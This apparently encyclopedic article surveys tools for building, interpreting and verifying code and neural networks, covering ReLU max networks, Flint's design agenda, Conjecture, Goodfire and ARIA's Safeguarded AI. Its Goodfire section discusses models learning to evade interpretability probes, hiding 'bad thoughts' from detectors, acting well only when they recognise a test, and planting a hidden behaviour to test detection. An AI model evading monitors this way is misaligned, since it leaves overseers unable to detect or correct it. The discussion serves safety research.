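# Interactive, machine-assisted tools for building, understanding and verifying software and neural networks

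## Code, neural networks and the three tasks of building, understanding and checking

Interactive, machine-assisted tools for software and neural networks are computer programs that help people build these systems, understand what they do and prove that they do what they should. Conventional software, whose instructions a person or an AI system wrote as code, has many such tools, including editors, debuggers, test suites and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying programs. Researchers have worked on formal methods since the 1960s, according to *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). A neural network is instead a function made of layers of arithmetic, and training on data sets the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights. The tools for neural networks are newer and weaker. Few environments handle both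 software and neural networks, though several groups have proposed one or built part of one.

The difficulty is already visible in a function small enough to hold in the head, the larger of two numbers.

### The same function as code and as a network

As code, the function is one comparison:

`if a > b then a else b`

That line contains everything a reader needs to understand it. The inputs have names, and the programming language defines what each symbol means, so two people who read the line will agree on what it does. In a larger program, the line would sit inside a function with a name such as `max`, which other parts of the program would call. The name could be misleading, but a reader could check it against the code inside the function.

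To write the same function as a network takes one extra ingredient, the rectifier or ReLU, an operation that leaves a positive number alone and turns anything else into 0. Then

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

With 7 and 3 the difference is 4, and 3 + 4 gives 7. With 3 and 7 the difference is −4, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the result is again 7. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, states this identity together with the small trick that makes it a standard network. In a standard network b cannot skip past the layer of ReLUs, so it has to travel through them, as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). That gives three units, ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b), and an output that adds the first two and subtracts the last. Stored in a file, the network is nine numbers (plus some constants that are all zero):

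(1, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1, −1).

Hardly anyone would recognise "the larger of two" in that list without doing the arithmetic. A single weight has no meaning by itself, because many different lists compute the same function. For example, doubling the first pair and halving the first number of the final triple leaves the function unchanged, since ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z).

The identity holds exactly for real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. If a = 1 and b = −10^20, the code returns 1, but in the network a − b rounds to 10^20, so the 1 is lost and the output is 0. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that a guarantee about a network in real-number arithmetic need not hold for the floating-point version that runs.

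### What training leaves behind

So far a person has chosen the weights, but in a trained network nobody chooses them individually. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what people do choose: an architecture, a dataset, an objective that scores the outputs, and a learning rule that starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design this process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

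Suppose that training on the max task leaves the first unit computing ReLU(0.98a − 1.01b) and gets every other weight right. For inputs 7 and 3, the network outputs 6.83, which is close to 7 but unsuitable if the answer must be one of the two inputs. The exact solution is still recognizable from these weights, but a real training run may not end up near it. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 networks of two ReLU units each were trained on XOR, a task with four possible inputs (the answer is yes if exactly one of two switches is on). Only the random starting weights differed. The paper reports six clusters of solutions, ranging in size from 25 to 88 networks, and does not claim that other training settings would produce no other solutions.

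Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on a version of the max example in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their 151 small transformers (the architecture behind large language models) learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 0.9992. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the average network gets some 13,000 of them wrong. Each network has roughly 8,300 weights, going by the dimensions in the paper, while code can do the same job with three comparisons.

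Training can sometimes do better than this. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes arithmetic as a persistent weakness, because networks that learn from input-output examples barely generalize to longer inputs. It presents a training method that recovers addition and multiplication exactly. Input-output pairs are not enough in general to identify every computable function, so the network has to train on observations of how the procedure behaves as it runs.

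### Three tasks that come apart

Construction means producing the program or network, by writing code or setting up a training run. Understanding means knowing how it arrives at its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues ask that this knowledge be good enough to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to serve some other practical purpose such as control. Verification means establishing that the program or network meets a stated requirement. With handwritten code, someone who has done one of these tasks has often come close to doing the others, but this is not true in general.

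Even a neural network that computes a function exactly can be built and verified without being easy to understand. Comparing numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, finds the largest of six with three ReLU layers, and mathematicians once conjectured that six numbers needed all three. Rueß and colleagues (2026) showed in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* that two layers are enough for up to twelve numbers. They found the networks by a computer search over exact fractions and checked the resulting identities with a separate program. Myrisiotis later used a search to find a differently organised network for six numbers, with 17 units in one layer and 41 in the next, and wrote a proof by hand that lets a reader follow how the terms cancel. Myrisiotis knows of no short proof like this for seven or more numbers, so the networks for seven to twelve numbers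 are proved correct, but it is still hard for a person to see why they work.

### Understanding: features and circuits

To understand code, one starts by reading it. Simon and colleagues argue that neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, even though an experimenter can record every weight and every activation (the output of a unit on a particular input). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from those weights and activations, what computation the network performs. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The same steps would work equally well for an engine or a piece of software.

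A trained neural network is hard to take apart because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity to which they assign a meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in activation space, or a particular weighted mixture of units. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable part of the computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that a circuit should be the smallest part of the network that can carry out that computation.

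The hand-made max network contains a simple example of a feature and of a circuit. Its unit ReLU(a − b) is active only when a is greater than b, and its value is then the difference between them, so "a is greater, by this much" is a fair label for the feature. The units ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b), with output weights of 1 and −1, form a circuit that passes b through unchanged. A 2022 student project, *mathematical circuits in neural networks*, uses similar pieces, including subtraction circuits and what its author calls "greaterness" detectors, to build a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers.

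The labels come easily here because a person designed the parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe a harder case, a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face). It used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. According to the same review, current methods for splitting networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations, so "feature" and "circuit" are still much looser terms than "function" or "variable" in programming.

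### Verification: specifications, proofs and checkers

Verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program or network must do. For the running example, it could require the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. Testing checks a program against its specification on some inputs, while formal verification proves that the program meets it on every allowed input. A beginner's program for finding the largest number often starts its "largest so far" at 0. It passes any test that uses only positive numbers, but given −3 and −5, it returns 0 instead of −3.

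We can prove that the one-line program at the start returns a value at least as large as both a and b by checking two cases. If a > b, it returns a, which is larger than b. Otherwise it returns b, which is at least a. The same proof works for the exact network because its ReLU has the same two cases.

Proofs about real programs are so long that people make mistakes in them. To catch these mistakes, people write the proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, where a small trusted checker accepts or rejects each step. Once the checker has accepted a proof, it doesn't matter whether an expert, a search program or a language model wrote it. Writing such proofs takes considerable work. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) used for Airbus control systems, needed roughly 100,000 lines of Rocq proof for 42,000 lines of compiler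 code, according to Brun and colleagues.

Trained networks also have provers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a neural network verifier as a tool that takes a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, then either finds a counterexample or concludes that none exists. For example, if a is fixed at 10 and b can be any number from 0 to 10, the right answer for the imperfect network above is always 10. The network's output is at least 9.7 for every such b, so that condition has no counterexample. The condition that the output is at least 9.8 has a counterexample at b = 9, where the output is 9.71.

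When only one ReLU matters, a person can settle such questions on paper. Each further ReLU can double the number of cases, and the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers are therefore large programs tuned for speed, and they may contain errors. To guard against this, some produce evidence, called a certificate, which a much simpler program can check independently.

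A more basic limit is that people tend to use networks for tasks that nobody can fully specify. No one can define "there is a pedestrian in this picture" in terms of pixel values. Instead, people usually verify narrower properties, such as robustness, which means that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output, even if that output is wrong.

### The person's part

"Machine-assisted" means that a program or an AI system proposes, searches or checks. "Interactive" means that a person directs the work in rounds and judges the results. Proof assistants have always worked this way. An engineer writes part of a proof, the assistant reports errors and remaining goals, and the engineer revises. In a more recent variant, language models helped Myrisiotis develop the six-number proof. Myrisiotis set the problem, guided the work and checked the mathematics.

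Deployed systems mix code and neural networks, which is one reason to want a single environment for both. Cordeiro and colleagues note that networks rarely run as stand-alone programs. In ACAS Xu, a well-known benchmark in their field, a network takes five measurements of an approaching aircraft and returns one of five pieces of steering advice, while conventional code supplies the measurements and acts on the advice. Proving that the aircraft will stay apart therefore involves the whole system. A proof about the network's raw numbers must still be connected to physical quantities in metres and seconds, and Cordeiro and colleagues call this missing connection the embedding gap.

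AI systems also now write a great deal of code. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of computing researchers, cites 2025 surveys in which between 83.5% and 90% of developers used AI in their work. These figures don't measure how much code AI writes, and the report finds that most use is still supervised and limited to localised pieces of code. But it also finds that AI now generates more code than people can review, and it recommends AI systems that deliver code together with a formal proof.

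With such systems, more of the person's work would go into the specification, where it is easy to make mistakes. For example, a specification for the maximum of a and b might omit the requirement that the result equal one of the inputs, and require only that it be at least a and at least b. A program that returns |a| + |b| satisfies that specification, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does.

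## Proposals to build AI systems that people can understand: Flint, Conjecture and Goodfire

Interpretability researchers usually start work after training, on a network that wasn't shaped to be understood. Others propose changing how the system is built. In *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint proposed automating the way engineers work, so that engineering could compete with training. In 2024 the AI company Conjecture proposed using language models inside programs that people can read. In February 2026 Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published a plan to keep training but control what each training example teaches.

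### Search and design

Flint contrasts two methods of engineering, search and design. In search, an engineer writes down an objective, and an optimization process evaluates many possible artifacts and keeps the one that scores best. Training a neural network is a form of search, although it adjusts one candidate in small steps instead of comparing finished ones. In design, people start with materials whose properties they know and build up from there, as they do when making a shed or a web app.

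On this account, design alternates between construction and factorization. Construction means putting pieces together until something works, as when a programmer writes one long function that calls several libraries and runs it to see what happens. Factorization means rearranging the result into parts that a person can describe briefly. For example, the programmer might move the forty lines that search for a minimum into a separate function. After that, they only need to remember that the function takes an objective and a starting point and returns the minimum. Too little factorization produces spaghetti code, but too much too early divides a problem elaborately before anyone understands it.

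Training builds a network, but its loop of scoring and adjusting does not favour networks that are easy to analyse. Flint also argues that most programs that run are a mess, and presumably most networks are too, so a process that does not aim for the few comprehensible ones will almost certainly not produce one.

He makes the idea more exact with three definitions:

- A *helpful story* is a description of an artifact that is both simple and accurate.
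- An *abstraction layer* is an artifact together with a helpful story about it.
- A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction joining them.

"Simple" means easy for a person to understand, not short. A ring in abstract algebra has a short definition that most people need training to understand, while a set of linked database tables takes longer to describe but is easier for them to follow. "Accurate" means that someone can treat the artifact as if it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. The limit on construction exists because parts always need some glue, and anyone who checks how the whole thing works has to read the glue at every level. If the amount per level has a fixed bound, nobody has to hold more than that in mind at once.

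A network that tells cats from dogs is an abstraction layer, because its behavior can be described briefly (it takes an image and returns a label with a probability) and programmers can build on it. It is not a comprehensible artifact, because nobody can describe its parts this simply. A car is comprehensible because people can describe both its engine and the engine's components. Centuries of botany have not made trees comprehensible in the same sense.

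Flint thinks that trust in a complicated artifact depends on this kind of structure, and he argues for this with an example that seems to favour training. Someone who has never heard of sorting algorithms needs a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, and a single wrong output will kill many people. This person can generate unlimited training examples with perfect labels and knows exactly which inputs are possible. Even if the trained network passes every test, the test set had a longest list and a largest number, and passing doesn't show that the network works far beyond them. Flint would trace numbers through the network, write pseudocode for larger and larger pieces of it, and then try to verify the pseudocode. The engineer therefore still has to do the factorization, but later, and on a trained network that is harder to factor than the original problem. Extracting programs from trained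 networks has since become a research topic.

### Automating design

The essay ends with a research agenda for building a computer system that produces artifacts together with helpful stories about them, and that improves with more computing power, as training does. Researchers would have to learn how a machine could write such stories and what makes them helpful to people, since simplicity and accuracy are only a first guess. They would also have to develop the story and the artifact together, because Flint expects that fitting a story to a finished artifact is much harder. Factorization seems to him the most mysterious part, because it is unclear how a program would find the right places to divide up a messy construction. He suggests modifying machine learning to produce stories as well, studying human engineers closely and automating some of their labour, or waiting for a new idea.

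Flint tried the second route on himself. For about five hours over three days, he wrote a script that sets up Google Cloud projects, and every ten minutes he noted what he was doing and why. Very little of it felt like search. He mostly followed recipes he already knew, and most of the work was construction, with an occasional factorization, such as moving a loop that polls the server into its own function. He lost some time to error code 403, which by convention signals a permission problem, but which the server returned because the project did not exist yet. His simple explanation of the server's behavior was wrong, and he discovered this by trying the call on projects that did and did not exist. This evidence comes from one programmer writing one small script, and Flint admits that he could have been searching without being aware of it.

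Flint also explains why existing methods did not satisfy him. Mike Wu and colleagues had trained medical networks so that a decision tree would closely approximate their outputs. The tree agreed with its network on 85 to 90% of test examples, but it described only the network's outputs, not how the network produced them, and it was no help where the two disagreed. Cynthia Rudin argues for models so simple that people can read them directly. Flint finds this stricter than necessary, since a good manual can make a 3D printer easy to understand even though it is hard to understand at sight.

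Readers who commented on the essay challenged its central distinction. One thought that "design" was a catch-all for something very complicated, and Flint conceded that automating it might turn out to be equivalent to the whole AI problem. He was hopeful because automated design would only have to match what training can already produce. He added that machine learning's problem statement sounds just as broad, and that the field made progress on it anyway. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because machine learning has a loop that works (score, adjust, repeat) and the essay offers nothing comparable for factorization. Automated design would also have to match more now than it would have in 2020, because trained systems have become more capable.

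The same reader pointed out that real engineering mixes design with search, because people design a thing, test it and usually need a few more attempts. Flint agreed, and saw something like local search in how a company's product changes over the years. But he thought that an engineer normally learns something general from a failed test, for example that a program's argument parser mistakes negative numbers for options. The engineer then corrects both the code and the story, while a gradient step corrects only the weights.

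A more damaging objection concerned a search that generates artifacts and stories together and keeps the pairs that score well. The story would not be the reason the artifact works, and it might merely sound right. Flint accepted this, and said that a process that only searches has no basis for telling a faithful story from an unfaithful one. His concession considerably weakens the first route in his agenda, which starts from machine learning. The remaining option is to build the artifact and its story together, piece by piece, and he had no procedure for that.

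Another reader observed that a formal proof can replace understanding. Given code and a proof that it sorts, anyone can rely on the code without understanding it, as with the two-layer maximum networks. The sorting example is much less persuasive here because "sorted" is easy to specify.

Proof does not help with the same reader's other example, a network that turns pictures of horses into pictures of zebras, because the task has no formal criterion of success. A good solution may also need more information about horses and zebras than a person can take in, however well organized. Automated design would be most useful for tasks like this, but nobody knows whether a designed solution exists for them. A convincing demonstration would be a system that builds an image classifier about as accurate as a trained one and describes each part well enough for a person to predict its outputs on unfamiliar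 images, or to replace one part without reading the others.

### Language-model calls inside readable programs

Conjecture plans to write as much as possible as code and to call a trained model only for the rest. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) use "cognitive software" for programs that carry out instructions one could write down for an intern but cannot yet express in ordinary code. They object that developers can currently test a large network only as a whole, and that a change that improves one evaluation score often worsens another.

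The basic unit is a call to a language model that looks like any other line of a program. Their example is

`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

which sends the text to a model and stores the answer in a variable. Ordinary code decides when the call happens, what information goes into it and what happens to the result. Take a program that goes through a thousand customer letters, asks a model whether each writer wants a refund, and counts the yeses. A programmer can read the loop and prove that the total equals the number of yeses. Whether each yes is correct depends on the model, but the programmer can test that question by itself on letters with known answers. In Flint's terms the call comes with a story ("returns a fluffy mammal") whose accuracy someone still has to establish. Errors also accumulate. If each of ten calls in a chain is right 95% of the time, and the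 errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

The roadmap has five phases, some of which Leahy and Alfour were already working on in parallel. The first is infrastructure, a hosted platform called Tactics that turns a short program like the one above into a web service and handles databases, logins and access to models. The second is CTAC, a programming language inspired by Ltac, which users of the proof assistant Rocq use to write procedures for finding proofs. In Ltac, the keyword `try` attempts a step and restores the earlier state of the proof if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar control over programs that call language models. They imagined further keywords such as `reflect`, which would have the model comment on a record of its own recent run, and `reify`, which would turn such a record into a reusable program. In December 2024 people could already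 try Tactics and CTAC, though Leahy and Alfour described CTAC as an early proof of concept.

The third phase, horizontal scaling, means covering more tasks without a more powerful model. It is inspired by Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing small JavaScript programs. Later programs can call earlier ones, and the network affects the game only through this code. The system therefore stores what it learns in files that a person can read, restrict or delete. People can review the code before it runs, watch and pause it while it runs, or study a record of the run afterwards.

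Voyager also shows how such a library can go wrong. It wrote sensible programs for crafting a chest and mining coal, but then others with names like `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`, where a programmer would have written one function that takes the number as an input. The code is readable, but this is again construction without factorization. Leahy and Alfour call keeping such a library in order the key problem of the phase, and propose better type systems, debuggers and measures of complexity for it. One way to tell whether they have solved it would be to test whether people can find and fix a fault among a thousand programs about as quickly as among ten.

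The fourth phase, vertical scaling, changes the network itself to handle things that do not fit into code, such as a writing style or a skill that has to be fast. Leahy and Alfour want to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check how it generalized, and undo the training if it generalized badly. Ideally, they would start with an "empty" language model, trained on patterns but not on facts, and add facts one by one. They judged this too expensive and turned to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They claim significant progress in the roadmap but give no results. A fair test would be for the developers to predict what a round of fine-tuning will teach the model, including side effects, and then check.

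The fifth phase, cognitive emulation, is the most speculative. Its programs would solve problems in steps that resemble human reasoning, so people and institutions could audit them in familiar ways. One milestone would be reusable software that encodes the proof techniques mathematicians mostly pass on by word of mouth.

The first three phases can use a language model as opaque as it is now, as long as each call is small enough to test. The fourth phase requires control over what a model learns in training, which Goodfire is working on directly.

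### Splitting a training step into labelled parts

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current training as guess and check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, change the data or the objective, and train again. The company wants to see what each example would teach a model and intervene before the model learns it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the success of this approach. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, mentions a first group of well-known customers and a $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation.

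The essay's example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. With ordinary training, the model can't learn one from these texts without the other.

To separate them, Goodfire starts from the gradient, which gives the direction of change that would reduce the model's error on the text. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and software gives it a label in plain language. The score of feature *i* is

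score(*i*) = average over positions *t* of *aᵢ*(*t*) × (*dᵢ* · *g*(*t*)),

where *dᵢ* is the feature's direction, *aᵢ*(*t*) is how active the feature is at position *t* in the text, and *g*(*t*) is the gradient with respect to the activations there, with its sign chosen to point towards lower error. Suppose for illustration that activations consist of two numbers, that arithmetic is the direction (1, 0) and pirate speech the direction (0, 1). If at some word the gradient is (0.2, 0.6) and the two features have activations of 2 and 1, arithmetic scores 0.4 and pirate speech 0.6. In Goodfire's real example the features that training would strengthen also include encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

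A user could then write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and the system would look for features with matching labels and keep them out of the update. Or a language model with a written set of principles could choose which features to keep out for each training text.

Goodfire warns that subtracting a feature's direction from the gradient, the obvious way to leave the feature out of training, eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. For example, suppose the strength of a pirate accent is *u* + *v*, where *u* is activity along the labelled direction and *v* is activity along a direction that the dictionary missed, and that matching the training texts requires a strength of 1. If an engineer holds *u* at 0, training pushes *v* to 1 to eliminate the error. The engineer is then worse off than before, because the model produces the accent through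 an unlabelled direction.

Goodfire's rule is therefore not to fight backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients. The LessWrong post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* explains when an intervention might hold. An intervention has to be extremely robust if getting round it is the only way to do well on the training task. If the task also has a solution that the developers want, getting round the intervention only has to be harder than learning that solution. Goodfire states that suitable algorithms exist and names several published methods as inspiration, but its essay gives no algorithm and no measurements for the pirate case. Goodfire also concedes that developers could solve this toy problem by ordinary means, such as training on synthetic arithmetic texts in plain English. To beat that, Goodfire's method would have to deliver the same gain in arithmetic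 without the accent, hold up over long training, and cost less than rewriting the texts.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first published test used a simpler method that did not split gradients. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an openly available Google model with about 12 billion weights. They used probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and estimate the probability that, for example, a claim is false. They trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that could search the web.

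Gemma first writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe picks out the individual claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. If a claim is rated likely to be false, the system shows it to Gemma again in a separate context, and Gemma must maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the reply. Gemma also rates the reply for legibility and relevance, and the product of these scores is the reward for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The main training run lasted 360 steps.

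The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each suspect claim, it generated 32 candidate replies and used the probes to choose among them. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 of the 58 points to the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, and 13 to corrections and retractions. They attribute the remaining 35 to inserting these replies while Gemma was still writing its answer, which reduced mistakes later in the answer.

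Only the 10-point reduction comes from a change in how the model writes without help. The rest requires running the probes alongside it. With the same monitoring and insertion but no extra training, the original Gemma reduced hallucinations by about as much as the trained model did without insertion (31%), so a large part of the effect does not come from training on features. The system corrected or properly retracted only about a third of the trained model's hallucinations. The monitor caught 56% of them, and of those the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

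The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not achieve this by saying less. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores stayed within a point of the original, and the tenth, on the general-knowledge test MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that the same job would cost $344,000 with Gemini and web search. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written ratings at picking the best of 256 replies from the original model, by nearly 15 percentage points, so the activations contain information that is missing from the written ratings. A weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. The researchers audited the labels by hand, but a consistent error by Gemini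 could have affected both the labels and the final grades.

### Training on the signal and checking with it

Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent check on a finished model, for example to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests is deceptive. If developers have already trained the model on interpretability signals, a clean result could mean either that the bad mechanism is gone or that it has taken a form the tool no longer detects. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), another LessWrong post, relates the company's plan to what critics call the most forbidden technique, in which developers penalise whatever "bad thoughts" a detector finds and the model learns to have the same thoughts undetectably. Its author was unsure whether choosing among labelled parts of a gradient avoids the problem. A reader replied that it would only if the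 developers could interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the pressure moves into the parts they do not understand, such as *v* in the accent example.

In the hallucination experiment, Goodfire tried to prevent the model from raising its reward by changing its activations while writing the same words. During training, it ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as that copy processed the new replies, so no gradient passed through the probes into the model in training. That model could raise its reward only by producing different text. It could still have learned to write false corrections that the probes would score as correct, but the share of corrections that Gemini graded as successful rose during training. Afterwards, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, though this comparison used a single training run.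 Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, calls this only a first data point, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimization might change the result. False claims are also a comparatively easy case because Gemini could look them up, whereas with deception there may be no outside grader to detect that a probe has stopped working.

For the general problem, Goodfire suggests using one set of techniques for training and a different set for testing. Sparse autoencoders and other tools that need little compute would guide training. Testing happens once, before release, so it could use tools that need much more, such as language models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents with plenty of time to investigate. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how networks represent information, which limits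 how independent the two sets can be, and calls all such solutions hypothetical until someone tests them thoroughly.

*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* argues that researchers should find out how much damage training on model internals does before they rule it out. Developers already train on behaviour, and access to internals might let them target things that behaviour does not reveal, such as whether a model acted well only because it recognised a test. The paper treats retraining the probe every hundred steps or so as more worrying than using one frozen probe, because retraining pushes the model towards representations that no probe can read. With a frozen probe, developers can probably train a fresh one afterwards. Its author also doubts that interpretability is a dependable check yet, and knows of no lie detector worth trusting.

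A commenter there answered that internals differ from behaviour because developers who train on a model's activations have nothing further back to examine. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. Another commenter suspected that reinforcement learning might do more harm than sending gradients through a probe, because a model that learns to avoid one probe through reinforcement learning might avoid others too. Researchers could test both worries by planting a known bad behaviour in a model, training against it with one interpretability tool, and asking a second team to look for it with tools not used in the training. It would be worrying if the model still showed the behaviour when triggered but the second team found no sign of it in the model's internals.

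## The Safeguarded AI toolkit: one mathematical language for code, physical systems and networks

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds the mathematics and software needed to prove that a machine stays within safe limits. Such a proof does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the neural network that controls the machine. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Under its plan, AI agents would write models, code and control systems, and a small trusted program would check the accompanying proofs. One mathematical language would describe code, physical equipment and neural networks, so that engineers could prove that a whole system meets its requirements.

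### From gatekeepers to tools

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, developed the underlying idea with Skalse and other colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They proposed that a powerful AI system's outputs should pass through a gatekeeper before they can affect the world. The gatekeeper has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an output, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the predicted effects against the specification.

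The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under such guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple. Her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives two reasons for changing the plan: AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

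Faster AI progress led ARIA to drop the programme's machine-learning strand. ARIA had invited applications for a single £18 million grant to train AI systems to use the toolkit, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues shortly before the deadline that he would probably choose none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the money to tools.

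ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview explains that the original plan had assumed that dangerous AI systems might not become openly available, and that this assumption had proved wrong. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose owners install it, so if attackers can get a comparable system without one, it makes sense to strengthen the software they would attack.

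### A common language for different kinds of system

A vaccine refrigerator has to stay between 2 and 8 °C. A differential equation describes how fast the air inside warms and cools. An automaton, which has a few states and rules for moving between them, describes the compressor switching on and off. Power cuts come at random, so an engineer might describe them with a Markov process, in which the present state determines the probabilities of the next one. A neural network that controls how hard the refrigerator cools would add a fourth kind of mathematics. Each kind has its own notation and software, but whether the vaccine stays cold depends on everything they describe.

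The theory teams are looking for a language more general than these notations, in which specialists can define their own notations and combine them. Ammann does not want to force every system into a single existing notation, because that would limit what the toolkit could model. The teams are using category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects, the connections between them and how those connections compose. Circuits, automata and the structure of a program can all be drawn as diagrams of connected parts. The theory has to define how a whole diagram behaves from how its parts behave, even if one part changes continuously and another switches at particular moments.

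The language also has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. If records show a power cut on one day in a hundred, the model can use that probability. But there may be no sensible probability for how long a nurse leaves the door open, only an upper limit, so the model has to allow for every duration up to that limit. Ammann calls this second kind Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

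Specifications can then combine time and probability, for example "with a probability of at least 99.9%, the air stays between 2 and 8 °C for the next 30 days". They can also limit how likely the system is to cause harm compared with doing nothing.

According to Ammann, neural networks pose more of a practical problem than a theoretical one, because a network is a continuous function and the language can already express those. The language only has to keep the arrays of weights visible so that algorithms can use them. The model can then include a network's exact arithmetic, but this doesn't help anyone understand the network, and the thesis makes no provision for features or circuits. Ammann's earlier essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), also rules out guarantees about the weights of large AI models. The networks inside a world model would be small, and the large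 model would remain an untrusted source of proposals.

Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. Codd's theory spread partly because almost anyone can use its basic structure, the table. Category theory is much less familiar, although Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users.

### Neural certificates

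It may be impossible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Ammann's alternative is a neural certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property and which is much easier to check than to find. The classic example, which long predates neural networks, is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles.

Suppose the air in the refrigerator is *x* degrees above its target, and the metal plate that cools it is *y* degrees above its own. Every minute,

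*x* becomes *x*/2 + *y*, and *y* becomes *y*/2.

Does the air always return to its target? If *x* starts at 0 and *y* at 1, the air error over the next three minutes is 1, 1 and 0.75, so it gets worse before it gets better. The sum *x*² + *y*² also rises at first, from 1 to 1.25. But the quantity

*V* = *x*² + 4*y*²

goes from 4 to 2, then 1.25, then about 0.63. To show that it falls from every starting point, subtract its value after a step from its value before:

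drop in *V* = *x*²/2 + (*x*/2 − *y*)² + *y*².

A sum of squares is never negative, and this one is zero only when both errors are zero. The drop is always at least a quarter of *V*, so *V* shrinks towards zero and both errors approach zero too. *V* never exceeds its starting value, so if it starts at 4, the air can never be more than 2 degrees off target.

The weight of 4 has to be searched for, since a weight of 1 fails. Checking it takes one line of algebra, regardless of who or what suggested it. Standard methods can find *V* for equations this simple, but there are usually none for a neural controller, so researchers train a second network to serve as *V*. A verifier looks for states where *V* fails to fall, and researchers use any it finds in the next round of training.

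For random systems, the corresponding object is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. If it also cannot be negative, the probability that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 in 100. So if engineers choose the quantity to be at least 100 times its starting value in every dangerous state, the system has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching one.

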